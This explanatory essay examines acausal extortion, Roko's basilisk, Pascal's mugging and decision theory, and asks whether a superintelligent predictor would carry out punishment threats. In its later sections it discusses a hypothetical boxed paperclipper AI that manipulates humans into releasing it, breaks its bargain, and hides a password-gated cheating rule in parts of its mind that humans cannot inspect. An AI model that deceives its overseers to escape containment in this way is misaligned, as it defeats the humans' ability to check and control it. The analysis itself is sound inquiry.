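# Can a capable predictor make the probability of a punishment threat arbitrarily small? The dispute over one in 10^24 and Pascal's mugging

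## What are threats from a predictor, and why do tiny probabilities matter?

A predictor is an agent that models another agent well enough to forecast its choices. In writing about punishment threats, the predictor is usually a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which nobody has built yet. Some people fear that a future superintelligence would work out from its model of them that they had known it might exist and had not helped to create it, and that it would punish them for this. Oddly, nobody has issued this threat. A future system cannot send a message back in time, so any force the threat has must come from the person's own reasoning about what the predictor would do.

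One reply to the fear of such threats is that a capable predictor would know its threat could not really have influenced the person, and so would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment. On this view, the probability that punishing is worthwhile can fall below even one in 10^24. Critics answer that no human can justify so small a number. A small number also may not help much, because a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous punishment can still give a large product. Philosophers call this puzzle Pascal's mugging.

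### Credence and expected value

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, given what that person knows. Two people with different information can hold different credences in the same claim without either making a mistake. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence that it will happen. The usual example, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* and elsewhere, is a lottery ticket. A ticket with one chance in 1,000 of winning $500 has an expected value of 50 cents, so paying a dollar for it is a bad bet.

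The same arithmetic applies to threats. Suppose a stranger demands $10 from a homeowner and threatens to do $5,000 of damage to the house otherwise. The homeowner's credence that refusing will lead to the damage is one in 1,000, and paying would certainly prevent it. Refusing has an expected cost of $5 and paying costs $10, so the homeowner should refuse. If the stranger threatens $50,000 of damage and the homeowner's credence stays the same, refusing has an expected cost of $50 and the homeowner should pay. The stakes are the threatened harm divided by the cost of complying, which is 500 in the first version and 5,000 in the second. Paying is the better choice whenever the credence multiplied by the stakes is more than one.

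The example assumes that the homeowner's credence does not change when the threat becomes ten times bigger, and that paying removes the danger completely. People who object to the arguments below often dispute one of these assumptions.

One in 10^24, or one in a trillion trillion, is slightly more than the probability of correctly predicting 80 fair coin flips in a row, which is one in 2^80, or about 8.3 in 10^25. It is also the probability that eight independent events all happen when each has one chance in 1,000. By the rule for the homeowner, a person with a credence this low should comply only if the stakes exceed 10^24. If complying costs a dollar, the harm would have to be worse than losing a trillion trillion dollars. No burglar could threaten that much harm, but this literature considers threats from other kinds of agents.

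### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person should believe in God, or try to, even if the probability that God exists is very low. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's table for one version of the argument, a believer receives an infinite reward if God exists and 250 units of value if not, while an unbeliever receives an infinite punishment if God exists and 200 units if not. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so the finite values don't affect the comparison, and a credence of one in 10^24 leads to the same choice as a credence of one in two. Removing the punishment doesn't change the advice because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, the expected utility is then infinite for wagering on God and finite for wagering against.

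The infinite reward in Pascal's wager gives the argument its force but also makes it easy to resist. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who rewards something else, including a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven. All the infinities are the same size, so a critic can argue that they cancel. Yudkowsky then described a case without infinities, in which a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

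The number is written in computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation, in which each added arrow repeats the previous operation. With one arrow, 3^3 is 27. With two, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 levels high, three to the power of three to the power of three and so on. The mugger's number has four arrows. It is finite, but nobody could write it out in ordinary digits, even with every atom in the known universe to write on.

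Yudkowsky chose 3^^^^3 because it is huge but quick to describe. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, sets the starting probability of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and each extra bit halves the probability. The story about magic powers needs a long program, so it starts with a very low probability. But a short program can compute 3^^^^3, so adding that number to the threat lowers the probability only a little further while vastly increasing the harm. Yudkowsky imagined a probability written as a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has characters, and then a 1. That fraction is far smaller than one in 10^24, but multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

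Yudkowsky worried about machines. A person would dismiss the mugger, but an AI that really calculated this way would let tiny differences between tiny probabilities decide everything it did. He wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution and put the problem to his readers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), crediting Yudkowsky with the name. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times its contents. Pascal refuses. Asked how likely the mugger is to keep a promise, he says perhaps one in 1,000, and the mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably refuses again, because his credence falls as the promise grows. He doubts that the man has 20,000 livres,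 so he thinks he is much less likely to receive that sum than the 100 first offered.

So the mugger offers happy days of life instead of money. He claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension who can supply any finite number of them, and he asks Pascal how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them as promised. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or one in 10^16. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be a fair bet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which makes the expected gain 100 days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. When he wonders aloud whether he is confused about infinity, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

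Bostrom's mugger makes a promise where Yudkowsky's makes a threat, but the calculation is the same. Pascal's credence was a hundred million times larger than one in 10^24. If it had been one in 10^24, the offer of 1,000 quadrillion days would have had an expected value of a millionth of a day, and he would have kept his wallet. But the mugger could then have promised 10^26 days, and the expected gain would again have been 100 days. A low credence protects Pascal only against offers up to a certain size, unless it keeps falling as the offers rise. Philosophers have suggested other solutions, including a limit on how much any outcome can be worth and a rule for ignoring very small probabilities, but none has won general agreement.

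### Choosing when someone has predicted the choice

The mugger stands in front of his victim and talks. A predictor in the future cannot, and to see how anyone could think that its decisions bear on a choice made today, it helps to start with a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that she would leave the $1,000 behind. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, the predictor has been right 99% of the time in the past. The payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets them out, are these:

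| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. If the agent treats her own choice as evidence about the forecast, one box has an expected value of $990,000 and two boxes only $11,000. With these payoffs, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for one box to have the higher expected value, calculated this way.

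Under causal decision theory, an agent should judge an act by what it would cause. In Newcomb's problem, her choice can't change whether the money is already in the box, so an agent who follows the theory takes both boxes. When critics point out that one-boxers end up richer, defenders of the theory reply that the problem rewards irrationality.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed. She should therefore take one box, because learning that she had done so would mean the million was very probably there.

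Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, tells an agent to treat her decision as the output of a fixed procedure and ask which output would lead to the best result. She takes one box because the predictor has a model of the same procedure. Whatever she decides, the model will very probably have produced the same output, just as two working calculators give the same answer to a sum without being connected.

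The functional and evidential theories agree here but disagree when no model of the agent is involved. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an invented case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Under the standard evidential theory, the agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. She smokes under the functional theory because the lesion involves no prediction of her decision, and she also smokes under the causal theory.

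Another of their examples has two players and is closer to the threats. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects because her choice has no effect on her twin. The twin reasons the same way, so both leave with $1,000. A functional decision theorist cooperates because she expects the same reasoning to reach the same conclusion in the other room. This is called acausal cooperation, and it requires no contact between the players, only that each has an accurate idea of how the other thinks.

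### Acausal extortion and Roko's basilisk

If two agents can bargain in this way, perhaps one can also extort the other. Acausal extortion is a threat that supposedly works through each side's reasoning about the other, with no message or physical influence passing from the threatener to the target. Suppose Bob is a program that will run many years from now. He will treat Alice well if she left him money and badly if she did not. Alice is alive today, knows Bob's exact code and is certain that someone will run it. So she has a reason to leave him the money, even though he does not exist yet.

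In July 2010 a user named Roko applied this idea to superintelligence on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Roko suggested that a future AI, benevolent in other respects, might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risks to humanity's survival but did not give everything they could spare to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would make people give more, which would make a good outcome more likely. The natural targets would be people who had thought about the argument, because they could best work out what the AI would do. The thought experiment became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because reading the argument was supposed to put the reader in danger. Roko meant it as a reason not to build an AI of this kind, though many later accounts present it as an appeal for donations.

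Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from the forum for about five years. He later said he had never thought the argument was correct, but was afraid that somebody might find a variant that worked, which could only do harm. One person had reportedly had nightmares about the argument. The ban drew more attention to it. Other websites took up the story, and many assumed that LessWrong's users must believe an argument their founder had tried so hard to suppress. In 2014 the magazine Slate called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time.

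Very few people seem to have been persuaded. Commenters on LessWrong rejected the argument when it appeared, mostly because an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for the past, and Yudkowsky made a fuller case along those lines in 2014. But someone can agree that the argument very probably fails and still think there is a small chance it works, and a superintelligence might be able to make a punishment last a very long time. That person is in much the same position as Pascal in the alley, except that he has no mugger whose honesty he can try to judge and can only consider what the predictor would gain.

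## Who said the probability could fall below one in 10^24, and what did they mean?

The figure of one in 10^24 entered the discussion of punishment threats when someone recalled an argument about another subject. A worried LessWrong user had asked the forum for one clear reason not to fear acausal extortion. The reason had to hold however deeply a person had thought about the subject, and it had to be more persuasive than the usual reasons for not paying Pascal's mugger. The user had seen people dismiss the threat by saying that anyone can simply commit to never giving in to blackmail. But there were replies to that argument, and replies to those replies, and the user couldn't tell whether they eventually led to a solid answer.

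One person answered that a superintelligence would rather trick people into expecting punishment than spend resources on punishing them. They argued that it would punish someone only if it was highly confident that the person's choice had depended on whether it would do so, and that no human understands a superintelligence well enough for their choice to depend on this. They also recalled an earlier exchange in which someone objected that even a small probability of the punishment being worthwhile might be enough, and asked whether a superintelligence could push the probability below "something crazy like 1/10^24". Nate Soares, who wrote the functional decision theory paper with Yudkowsky, replied, "Flatly: yes."

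### The dialogue behind the quotation

The answer gave no source for this, but its author was very probably remembering a dialogue in Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). In the dialogue, an interlocutor asks whether an AI could drive a certain probability below 10^-24, and Soares replies, "Frankly: yes." The figure is the same as in the answer, and the reply differs by one word. But Soares made up the interlocutor, and they are discussing whether the AI would pay a debt, not a threat to punish anyone.

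Soares was arguing against the hope that a hostile AI might leave humanity a few stars as part of a bargain. His example is a "paperclipper", an imaginary superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Humans have it in a box and can choose whether to release it. Once free, it could turn everything within reach into paperclips, so it might promise humans half the universe in return for its release. Soares thinks a real superintelligence would manipulate the humans into opening the box, but he supposes for the sake of argument that it can't.

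Long after its release, the paperclipper has to decide whether to keep its promise. It will do so only if that gets it more paperclips, so it asks whether the humans would have left the box shut if it had been going to cheat. Suppose they had glanced at its code and guessed they had a 50% chance of receiving half the universe. That is a quarter of the universe on average, which might have seemed better than anything they could expect from the next AI, so they opened the box. They would have made the same guess about a cheat whose code looked the same to them. The humans would therefore have released the paperclipper even if it was going to cheat, and cheating gets it twice as many paperclips.

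The interlocutor then asks for only a single star system, which is about 10^-24 of the resources in the reachable universe but would still let humanity do a great deal. Soares does not write out the calculation that makes this fraction matter, but it resembles the one for the homeowner and the stranger. If release is worth the whole universe to the paperclipper, giving up a star system is worthwhile as long as there is more than one chance in 10^24 that the release depended on its willingness to do so. The interlocutor therefore wants to know whether an AI could be confident that the probability is lower than that. The fraction is a rough guess made in passing, and a request for a planet or a galaxy would have given a different number.

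Soares thought an AI could be sure enough to put the probability below one in 10^24. He estimated the evidence required at "75ish" independent coin tosses, though it actually takes 80. If a human really had failed to look at the relevant part of the AI's code, he expected that a superintelligence could establish this with that much confidence. It might use a star's worth of resources to study how humans think, and might have brain scans to work from. He called disbelief in such probabilities "a very human reaction", but also said that his own view was a guess. The remembered version omits that caveat, which makes him sound more certain than he was.

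The remembered version also leaves out a concession. When the interlocutor protests that humans must have at least some tiny ability to tell a friendly AI from a hostile one, Soares agrees. He even accepts that a human has a better than one in 10^24 chance of making a decision truly depend on what a particular AI would do. But both success and failure would leave traces. If one human in a million succeeds, an AI that examined all million closely enough could end up almost certain which one had succeeded and almost certain that the other 999,999 had failed. Before looking, the AI would give each human a one in a million chance of success. Soares's tiny number is the probability it would give, after studying the evidence, to a particular human who had in fact failed.

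At least one reader did not accept Soares's conclusion even for star systems. This commenter thought Soares had dealt with the hope of receiving half the universe, but had not shown that a hostile AI would refuse to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want. The commenter also thought Soares came close to admitting this. Soares says that his numbers or arguments might be wrong somewhere, in which case humanity might get "a few kilograms of computronium", meaning matter arranged to run computations.

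The reasoning about dependence applies to punishment too, but the figure doesn't. A predictor that hands over what it owes and a predictor that carries out a threat are both spending resources on a choice that has already been made. This makes sense for a predictor interested only in results if the choice depended on it. Punishing one simulated person might take far fewer resources than giving up a star system, so punishment could be worthwhile at an even lower probability. But one frightened person's help is worth much less to an AI than its release from a box, which raises the required probability. Neither Soares nor the person who remembered his reply worked out what the probability would be for punishment. The threats elsewhere in Soares's dialogue are by humans against the AI. The interlocutor proposes them, and Soares expects the AI to ignore them.

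### Three different probabilities

The remembered question begins with the probability that punishing would be worthwhile and ends with "the probability of me doing this", where "this" is ambiguous. A frightened reader could easily take the second phrase to mean the chance of being punished. At least three probabilities are involved, and they can differ greatly.

Soares's original question was about the probability of dependence, which is the predictor's own credence that the human's choice varied with whether the predictor would follow through or bluff. His interlocutor asks how likely it is that the human "was sensitive" to whether the AI would pay. The person who recalled the exchange explained the "yes" by adding that a superintelligence would know the human had no way of telling. Both remarks concern what the predictor can find out about the human, so the quoted words fit the probability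 of dependence best.

The probability that the predictor punishes is different from the probability of dependence. Suppose a predictor cares only about results, and punishing is worthwhile for it when the probability of dependence is above one in 10^24. It will certainly punish if it puts that probability at one in 10^20, and certainly won't if it puts it at one in 10^25. It has no reason to punish one person in every 10^25 to match the probability. A predictor that was cruel, or that was built to carry out every threat regardless of the results, could punish a person whose choice it knew had not depended on anything.

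The probability could also mean the person's own credence that the punishment will happen. The person can't study their own brain with the resources of a star, and doesn't know whether the predictor will ever exist, what it will want or whether Soares's reasoning is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 10% chance that a superintelligence able to punish them will exist, a 1% chance that the reasoning about dependence is wrong, and a 1% chance that they will be punished if it is wrong. Their product is one in 100,000, and calculating it doesn't involve the predictor's one in 10^24. So this person could accept all of Soares's reply and still hold a credence ten billion billion times higher than the predictor's.

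In the LessWrong thread, the questioner thought that responding to the threat rather than ignoring it would almost certainly change the probability of something significant happening by more than one in 1,000, and perhaps by more than one in 100. A more sceptical user argued that, for the punishment to happen, enough of the person's brain state would have to survive, and the future being would have to find it worthwhile to simulate the person and then choose torture over every other use of the simulation. This user's best guess was one in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100. Even that is a hundred trillion times larger than one in 10^24. Whether any human could justify going so low is a separate dispute.

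By the rule for the homeowner, what a person ought to do depends on the stakes and on how much complying would change the probability of punishment, as well as on their credence. If the punishment were just as likely either way, complying would achieve nothing, even at a credence of one in two. The questioner was therefore right to give a figure for the difference. Whether the person ought to worry is a separate question, because worrying doesn't reduce the probability of punishment and can make someone miserable for months.

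### Advice for people who are frightened

Raemon (2023) writes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month, LessWrong's moderators get a new user who is afraid of Roko's basilisk or something like it. Other users explain why the threat doesn't work, and the new user replies with an edge case that the explanation didn't cover. Something similar happened in the thread *is acausal extortion possible*, where someone told a worried poster that nobody knows whether other possible worlds exist. The poster thanked them and asked for an argument that would still work if those worlds do exist.

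Raemon, a moderator, came to think that no explanation would satisfy these people. They are often in an anxiety loop, where each attempt to settle the question gives them more to worry about. Raemon suggests that anyone who has been distressed for over a week consider why they are still thinking about it. It could be a proportionate response to an important question, or curiosity. Raemon thinks it is more likely that the fear is no longer about the original question, or that the person was already anxious for another reason and came to focus on the basilisk. Raemon admits that this is hard for the person to judge.

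Most of Raemon's advice is ordinary, such as sleep, decent food, time with friends and exercise, starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is a struggle. Raemon also recommends that anyone with persistent, intrusive thoughts about extortion ask a psychiatrist whether they have symptoms of depression or anxiety that need treatment. Raemon's offhand guess is that this matters in more than 30% of cases that last over a month. A therapist may help too, and one commenter pointed out that the therapist doesn't have to understand acausal trade to treat anxiety about it. For people whose friends have brushed the problem off, Raemon provides a script for asking a friend to take the worry seriously for a couple of hours, over one or two conversations, so that the worried person can understand it well enough to move on. Raemon expects talking face to face or by video to be more reassuring than typing.

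For people who can't stop thinking about the subject, Raemon suggests a less frightening part of it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued that distant civilisations would mostly reason, much as moral philosophers do, about norms that many of them could accept, rather than simulate one another to strike private bargains. A person could think about what a society of such civilisations would want instead of thinking about a lone blackmailer. But one commenter, who had been thinking about acausal extortion for about ten months, found that Critch's account made the idea a little scarier and still felt stuck after reading Raemon's advice.

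Raemon didn't claim to know what works, and had never seen anyone who was really worried stop worrying. But Raemon knew roughly 100 people who took acausal trade seriously and weren't afraid of extortion. They had jobs and hobbies and got on with their lives.

Raemon also gives a more general reason to stop. Thinking about acausal extortion probably makes a person more vulnerable if the danger is real, and wastes time if it isn't. This leaves out a possibility Raemon had listed earlier, that the danger is real and something useful can be done about it. Raemon sets that possibility aside because he believes this kind of extortion doesn't work on humans at all, and quotes Yudkowsky's 2014 statement that nobody on Earth knew enough to get themselves blackmailed this way even on purpose. The questioner in the LessWrong thread had read Raemon's post and was not reassured. Another commenter had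 predicted that frightened readers would resent being told to move on without an argument about the threat itself.

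## Why would a predictor have no reason to carry out the punishment?

Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth knew enough to get themselves blackmailed comes from a Reddit comment. The bibliography of *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article on such thought experiments as a kind of implicit religion, dates the comment to 4 August 2014. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon called it "still a fairly good explanation". Yudkowsky argued about what the predictor would gain and gave no probability. A figure like Soares's one in 10^24 matters only when somebody compares that gain with what the predictor would give up to get it.

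### Yudkowsky's argument

By the time the predictor exists, punishing someone uses up resources and can't change whether they helped, so a predictor that follows causal decision theory would not do it. In the story of Alice and Bob, Bob couldn't extort anything from Alice if he followed that theory, because she could see from his code that he would never spend money to punish a choice she had already made.

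Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle, but he didn't think it settled the matter. Several rival theories, including a forerunner of functional decision theory that he invented, allow psychological twins to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. These theories may also give a predictor a reason to punish someone in the past, so anyone who accepts them needs a further reason to think the threat fails.

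A predictor with such a theory might still carry out the punishment after seeing that the person had refused. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same kind of reasoning from the victim's side. Their agent Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, has received a letter from a blackmailer who can predict her, demanding $1,000. When she imagines refusing, she pictures a world in which the letter never arrived, because the blackmailer would have foreseen her refusal and not sent it. Agents who reason this way get fewer such letters, even though Fiona seems to be ignoring the one she already has. In the same way, a predictor facing someone who has refused could imagine punishing them and picture a world in which that person had helped instead. That picture is accurate only if the person's choice depended on what the predictor would do.

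Yudkowsky thought the predictor would much rather bluff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does best by convincing the other player that both will cooperate, and then defecting. For the predictor, cooperating would mean using resources to carry out the punishment, and defecting would mean letting the person believe in the punishment without carrying it out. If the person helps out of fear, a bluffing predictor has got everything it wanted. If the person refuses, the predictor loses their help whether or not it was bluffing, and following through would also use up resources. So if the person would make the same choice either way, the predictor gains nothing by following through.

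A predictor gains from being willing to carry out the punishment only if the person can tell it apart from a predictor that is bluffing, and would help the first but refuse the second. Yudkowsky thought two AIs might manage something similar if they knew a great deal about each other and both badly wanted to cooperate. He didn't think a human could, and he asked why anyone would go to so much trouble to give a blackmailer a reason to hurt them. In 2010 he had told Roko, less politely, that only thinking about blackmailing superintelligences in sufficient detail could give them a motive to follow through. Whether a rough idea of the predictor would be enough is also disputed. One commenter on Raemon's post agreed that the threat probably fails between humans and AIs, but worried about what would happen once advanced AIs could threaten one another.

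The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is inexact because Soares's paperclipper has to keep its side of the deal after the humans have done what it wanted, whereas a predictor has to carry out a threat only when the threat fails. If its threats always worked, the predictor would never have to punish anyone and would lose nothing by being willing to. The argument for bluffing is therefore strongest when the person would probably refuse anyway.

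The argument also doesn't stop anyone from falling for the bluff. If the predictor is bluffing, a person who gives money to an AI project out of fear has lost the money, even though they would not have been punished for refusing.

Yudkowsky added that there were other obstacles, which he would not describe in case his reasoning had a flaw. The questioner in the LessWrong thread listed these undisclosed objections among the reasons people gave for not worrying, but suspected that Yudkowsky might just want fewer people to think about the subject. Others can't evaluate objections he hasn't disclosed, so the case depends on the ones he published.

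### A model of the predictor's choice

Yudkowsky made his argument in words. The model below is a reconstruction of it, and neither he nor Soares wrote it in this form.

Let *B* be what the predictor gains if one particular person helps, and let *k* be what it loses by punishing that person, measured in the same units, whether computing time, energy or paperclips. The predictor isn't certain how the person makes decisions, so it considers three possibilities. The person might help whether or not the predictor would really punish them (with probability *c*), refuse in either case (*r*), or help only if the punishment was real (*e*). These probabilities add up to one, and *e* is the probability of dependence.

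| How the person decides | Probability | Result if the predictor would follow through | Result if it would bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps either way | *c* | *B* | *B* |
| Refuses either way | *r* | −*k* | 0 |
| Helps only if the punishment is real | *e* | *B* | 0 |

A predictor that would follow through can expect (*c* + *e*)*B* − *rk*, while one that would bluff can expect *cB*. The difference is *eB* − *rk*, so following through is better only if *e* is greater than *rk*/*B*. For someone who would probably refuse anyway, *r* is close to one, so the break-even value of *e* is roughly *k*/*B*. If the predictor loses a thousandth as much by punishing as it gains from the person's help, it should be willing to follow through when there is more than about one chance in 1,000 that the person's choice depends on whether the predictor would punish a refusal.

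Someone who would help either way adds the same amount to both totals, so *c* doesn't affect the comparison. A predictor could be almost sure that a frightened person will help and still have no reason to mean the threat. The table leaves out people who would help a bluffer but refuse a predictor that meant it, perhaps out of defiance. Including them would make following through less attractive, because the predictor would lose their help and also have to punish them.

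### What would it cost to punish one person?

Nobody knows what resources a superintelligence would need to carry out a punishment. If it tormented a simulated copy of the person, it would mostly need computing power. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003), which considers whether people alive today might already be in a simulation, cites estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human mind. One estimate, based on reproducing the function of a piece of nervous tissue in the retina, is 10^14 operations per second. Another, based on the number of synapses in the brain and how often they fire, is between 10^16 and 10^17. Bostrom thought simulating the surroundings would add comparatively little, because the simulator only has to fill in what somebody might notice.

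Bostrom counted 30 million seconds in a year, so 50 years is 1.5 billion seconds. Simulating one brain for that long would take between 1.5 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations. He also cited a rough figure of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Even if the simulation took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, such a computer could finish it in 1.5 × 10^-16 seconds.

Bostrom miscalculated the number of operations needed to simulate all of human history. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each and printed a total of 10^33 to 10^36 operations, but his own figures multiply to between 1.5 × 10^34 and 1.5 × 10^37, 15 times as many. An earlier version of the paper, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), gave a lower total of 10^32 to 10^35. He said that an error of several orders of magnitude would make little difference to his argument. The mistake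 also doesn't affect the computation needed to simulate one life, which comes directly from the estimates for a single brain. But those estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, and he acknowledged that simulating the insides of synapses in detail might take more.

The gain is harder to estimate, because one person's help would make very little difference to whether anyone builds a superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the help raises the probability of a superintelligence by one in a billion, and that the superintelligence would then run a single planetary computer for a billion years. On average, the help is worth one year of the computer's time, or 3 × 10^49 operations. The break-even probability is then between 5 in 10^27 and 5 in 10^24, depending on the estimate used for the brain. The answer changes with the assumed gain, but *k*/*B* could plausibly be about as small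 as Soares's figure, or smaller.

### When a small probability isn't small enough

Pointing out that a human is very unlikely to have understood a superintelligence isn't enough to reassure the questioner, who thought a superintelligence would probably care about tiny changes in its chance of controlling a whole universe. In a later post, the questioner argued that the resources needed for the simulations could deter a predictor only if they were worth more than the extra chance of existing.

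Suppose the predictor estimates a one-in-a-billion chance that the person's choice depended on whether it would follow through, so *e* is 10^-9. With the higher figure for operations used and the invented gain above, following through brings in 3 × 10^40 operations on average and uses 1.5 × 10^26. The average gain is 200 trillion times the operations used, so the predictor should still be willing to carry out the threat, even though it is almost certain that the threat made no difference to this person.

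If *e* is zero, the same punishment still takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations and gains the predictor nothing. The predictor should therefore bluff, however little computation punishing takes and however valuable the help would have been. A causal decision theorist reaches this answer without studying the person. Under the other theories, the predictor has to study the person, and it would be surprising if the evidence ever justified a probability of exactly zero.

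Soares claimed only that the probability could fall below one in 10^24. If simulating a brain takes as much computation as Bostrom's higher estimate, the break-even probability is 5 in 10^24, so Soares's figure would be low enough. At the lower estimate, one in 10^24 would be 200 times too high. Even someone who accepts Soares's figure would therefore need to know more about the resources punishing would take and the value of the help before concluding that the predictor would bluff.

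The predictor also has to look at the evidence about a person. Before studying anyone, it might give each human the one in a million chance from Soares's example, which is far above the break-even probability. But it probably has enough computing power to check. With the computation needed for a 50-year simulation, it could simulate the person's last week before the decision about 2,600 times, if it had good enough records of their brain. It could still get the answer wrong.

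Simulating a million years of punishment would take 20,000 times as much computing as simulating 50 years, which raises the higher break-even probability from 5 in 10^24 to one in 10^19. A bluff takes no computing, so the worse the punishment a person imagines, the more computing the predictor saves by not carrying it out. This doesn't help the person in the example, whose probability of one in a billion is still ten billion times the break-even probability.

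The questioner suggested that the predictor could reduce its losses by carrying out the punishment only in universes that happened to have some rare, random feature. If it punished one time in 1,000, its average loss and the break-even probability would both be 1,000 times lower, provided that people's choices depended on the threat just as much as before. That condition seems unlikely to hold, because a person would now have to distinguish a predictor that never punishes from one that hardly ever does.

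The risk of retaliation may deter the predictor more than the computing that punishment would use. The questioner also considered that a superintelligence that cared about living things might attack one that tortured them, or take some of its resources. In the example with *e* at 10^-9, the expected gain is one part in 10^18 of everything the predictor would ever have. If punishing people raised the chance of losing everything by more than one in 10^18, the predictor would do better to bluff. The questioner thought the danger of retaliation was probably very small, and that hostile superintelligences might outnumber and defeat the friendly ones. Nobody can say whether the danger is greater or less than one in 10^18. Someone who thinks tiny probabilities give the predictor a reason to punish should also count those that give it a reason not to, such as the chance of retaliation.

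### What if the predictor has other reasons to punish?

The argument is about a predictor that punishes only if doing so helps it achieve a goal. In the LessWrong thread, the sceptical user who put the chance at one in 10 billion thought that the punishment would require anger or a similar motive, because the victim could no longer affect anything. The questioner replied that no anger was necessary if the logic of the threat was sound. Yudkowsky's reasoning applies to the predictor the questioner described, but not to one that punishes out of anger.

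In the model, any satisfaction the predictor gets from punishing reduces *k*. Since a 50-year simulation uses at most 1.5 × 10^-16 seconds of the planetary computer's time, a very slight taste for revenge would make the predictor punish people whatever the value of *e*. An equally slight dislike of causing pain could double *k*, and a stronger one could make *k* far too high for punishment to be worthwhile. If the simulation takes this little computing time, the predictor's attitude to hurting people probably matters much more than the computing time does.

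The predictor might also punish people to build a reputation. Punishing a thief can't undo the theft, but it may deter other people who hear about the sentence. A superintelligence that expected to make more threats could have the same reason to punish people who had already decided not to help build it, and causal decision theory would allow this. But outsiders would find it hard to check what had happened inside a private simulation, so the predictor might be able to fake the punishment. It would have to carry out the punishment only if its audience could detect a fake, which another superintelligence might be able to do.

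It is also uncertain which decision theory the predictor would follow. One user in the thread pointed out that an AI that began with causal decision theory might want to become an agent that keeps its threats and promises, because other agents would then take them seriously. But it would expect this to help only in dealings that began after the change, so it would have no reason to punish people for choices they made before it existed, including choices they make today. The questioner answered that an AI might already have adopted a non-causal theory by the time it became superintelligent, and would then have no reason to go back. The other user replied that learning about such a theory doesn't make an AI follow it, and that an AI wouldn't reason this way unless somebody had designed it to.

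## Must the threatened person understand the predictor in detail?

A predictor that cares only about results should bluff unless the person's choice depends on whether it would really punish them. Yudkowsky thought the choice could depend on this only if the person had "very strong knowledge" of the predictor, which no human has. The questioner in the LessWrong thread feared that a rough idea of the predictor might be enough.

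The same test works for every version of this disagreement. It replaces the future predictor with one that the person would fear just as much but that would never punish anyone. If the person would still do the same thing, their choice didn't depend on the punishment being real.

### Understanding most of a mind

Soares's humans fail the test. They had a reason for their 50% guess that the paperclipper would share the universe, since its code looked to them like that of an agent that keeps its bargains. But they would have made the same guess about a cheat with similar code.

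Studying the predictor more closely might not have helped. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares points out that a paperclipper willing to share would want the humans to understand it, so that they would let it out. But it has an even stronger reason to look honest and then cheat. As long as parts of its mind are too complicated for the humans to follow, a cheating paperclipper could offer them any argument that an honest one could.

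Suppose the humans study the paperclipper until they understand most of its mind, and everything they understand looks honest. In a part they can't follow, it has hidden a rule to keep its bargains only with agents who know its password, which is "potato". The paperclipper would deal honestly with an alien superintelligence that could read its whole mind and find the password, but it would cheat the humans, who don't know there is one.

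Soares therefore thinks that people would have to understand the paperclipper's mind in depth, and check all of it, to make their decision depend on its decision. He suspects that anyone who could do this would also know enough to build a friendly AI, and wouldn't need to bargain with a hostile one.

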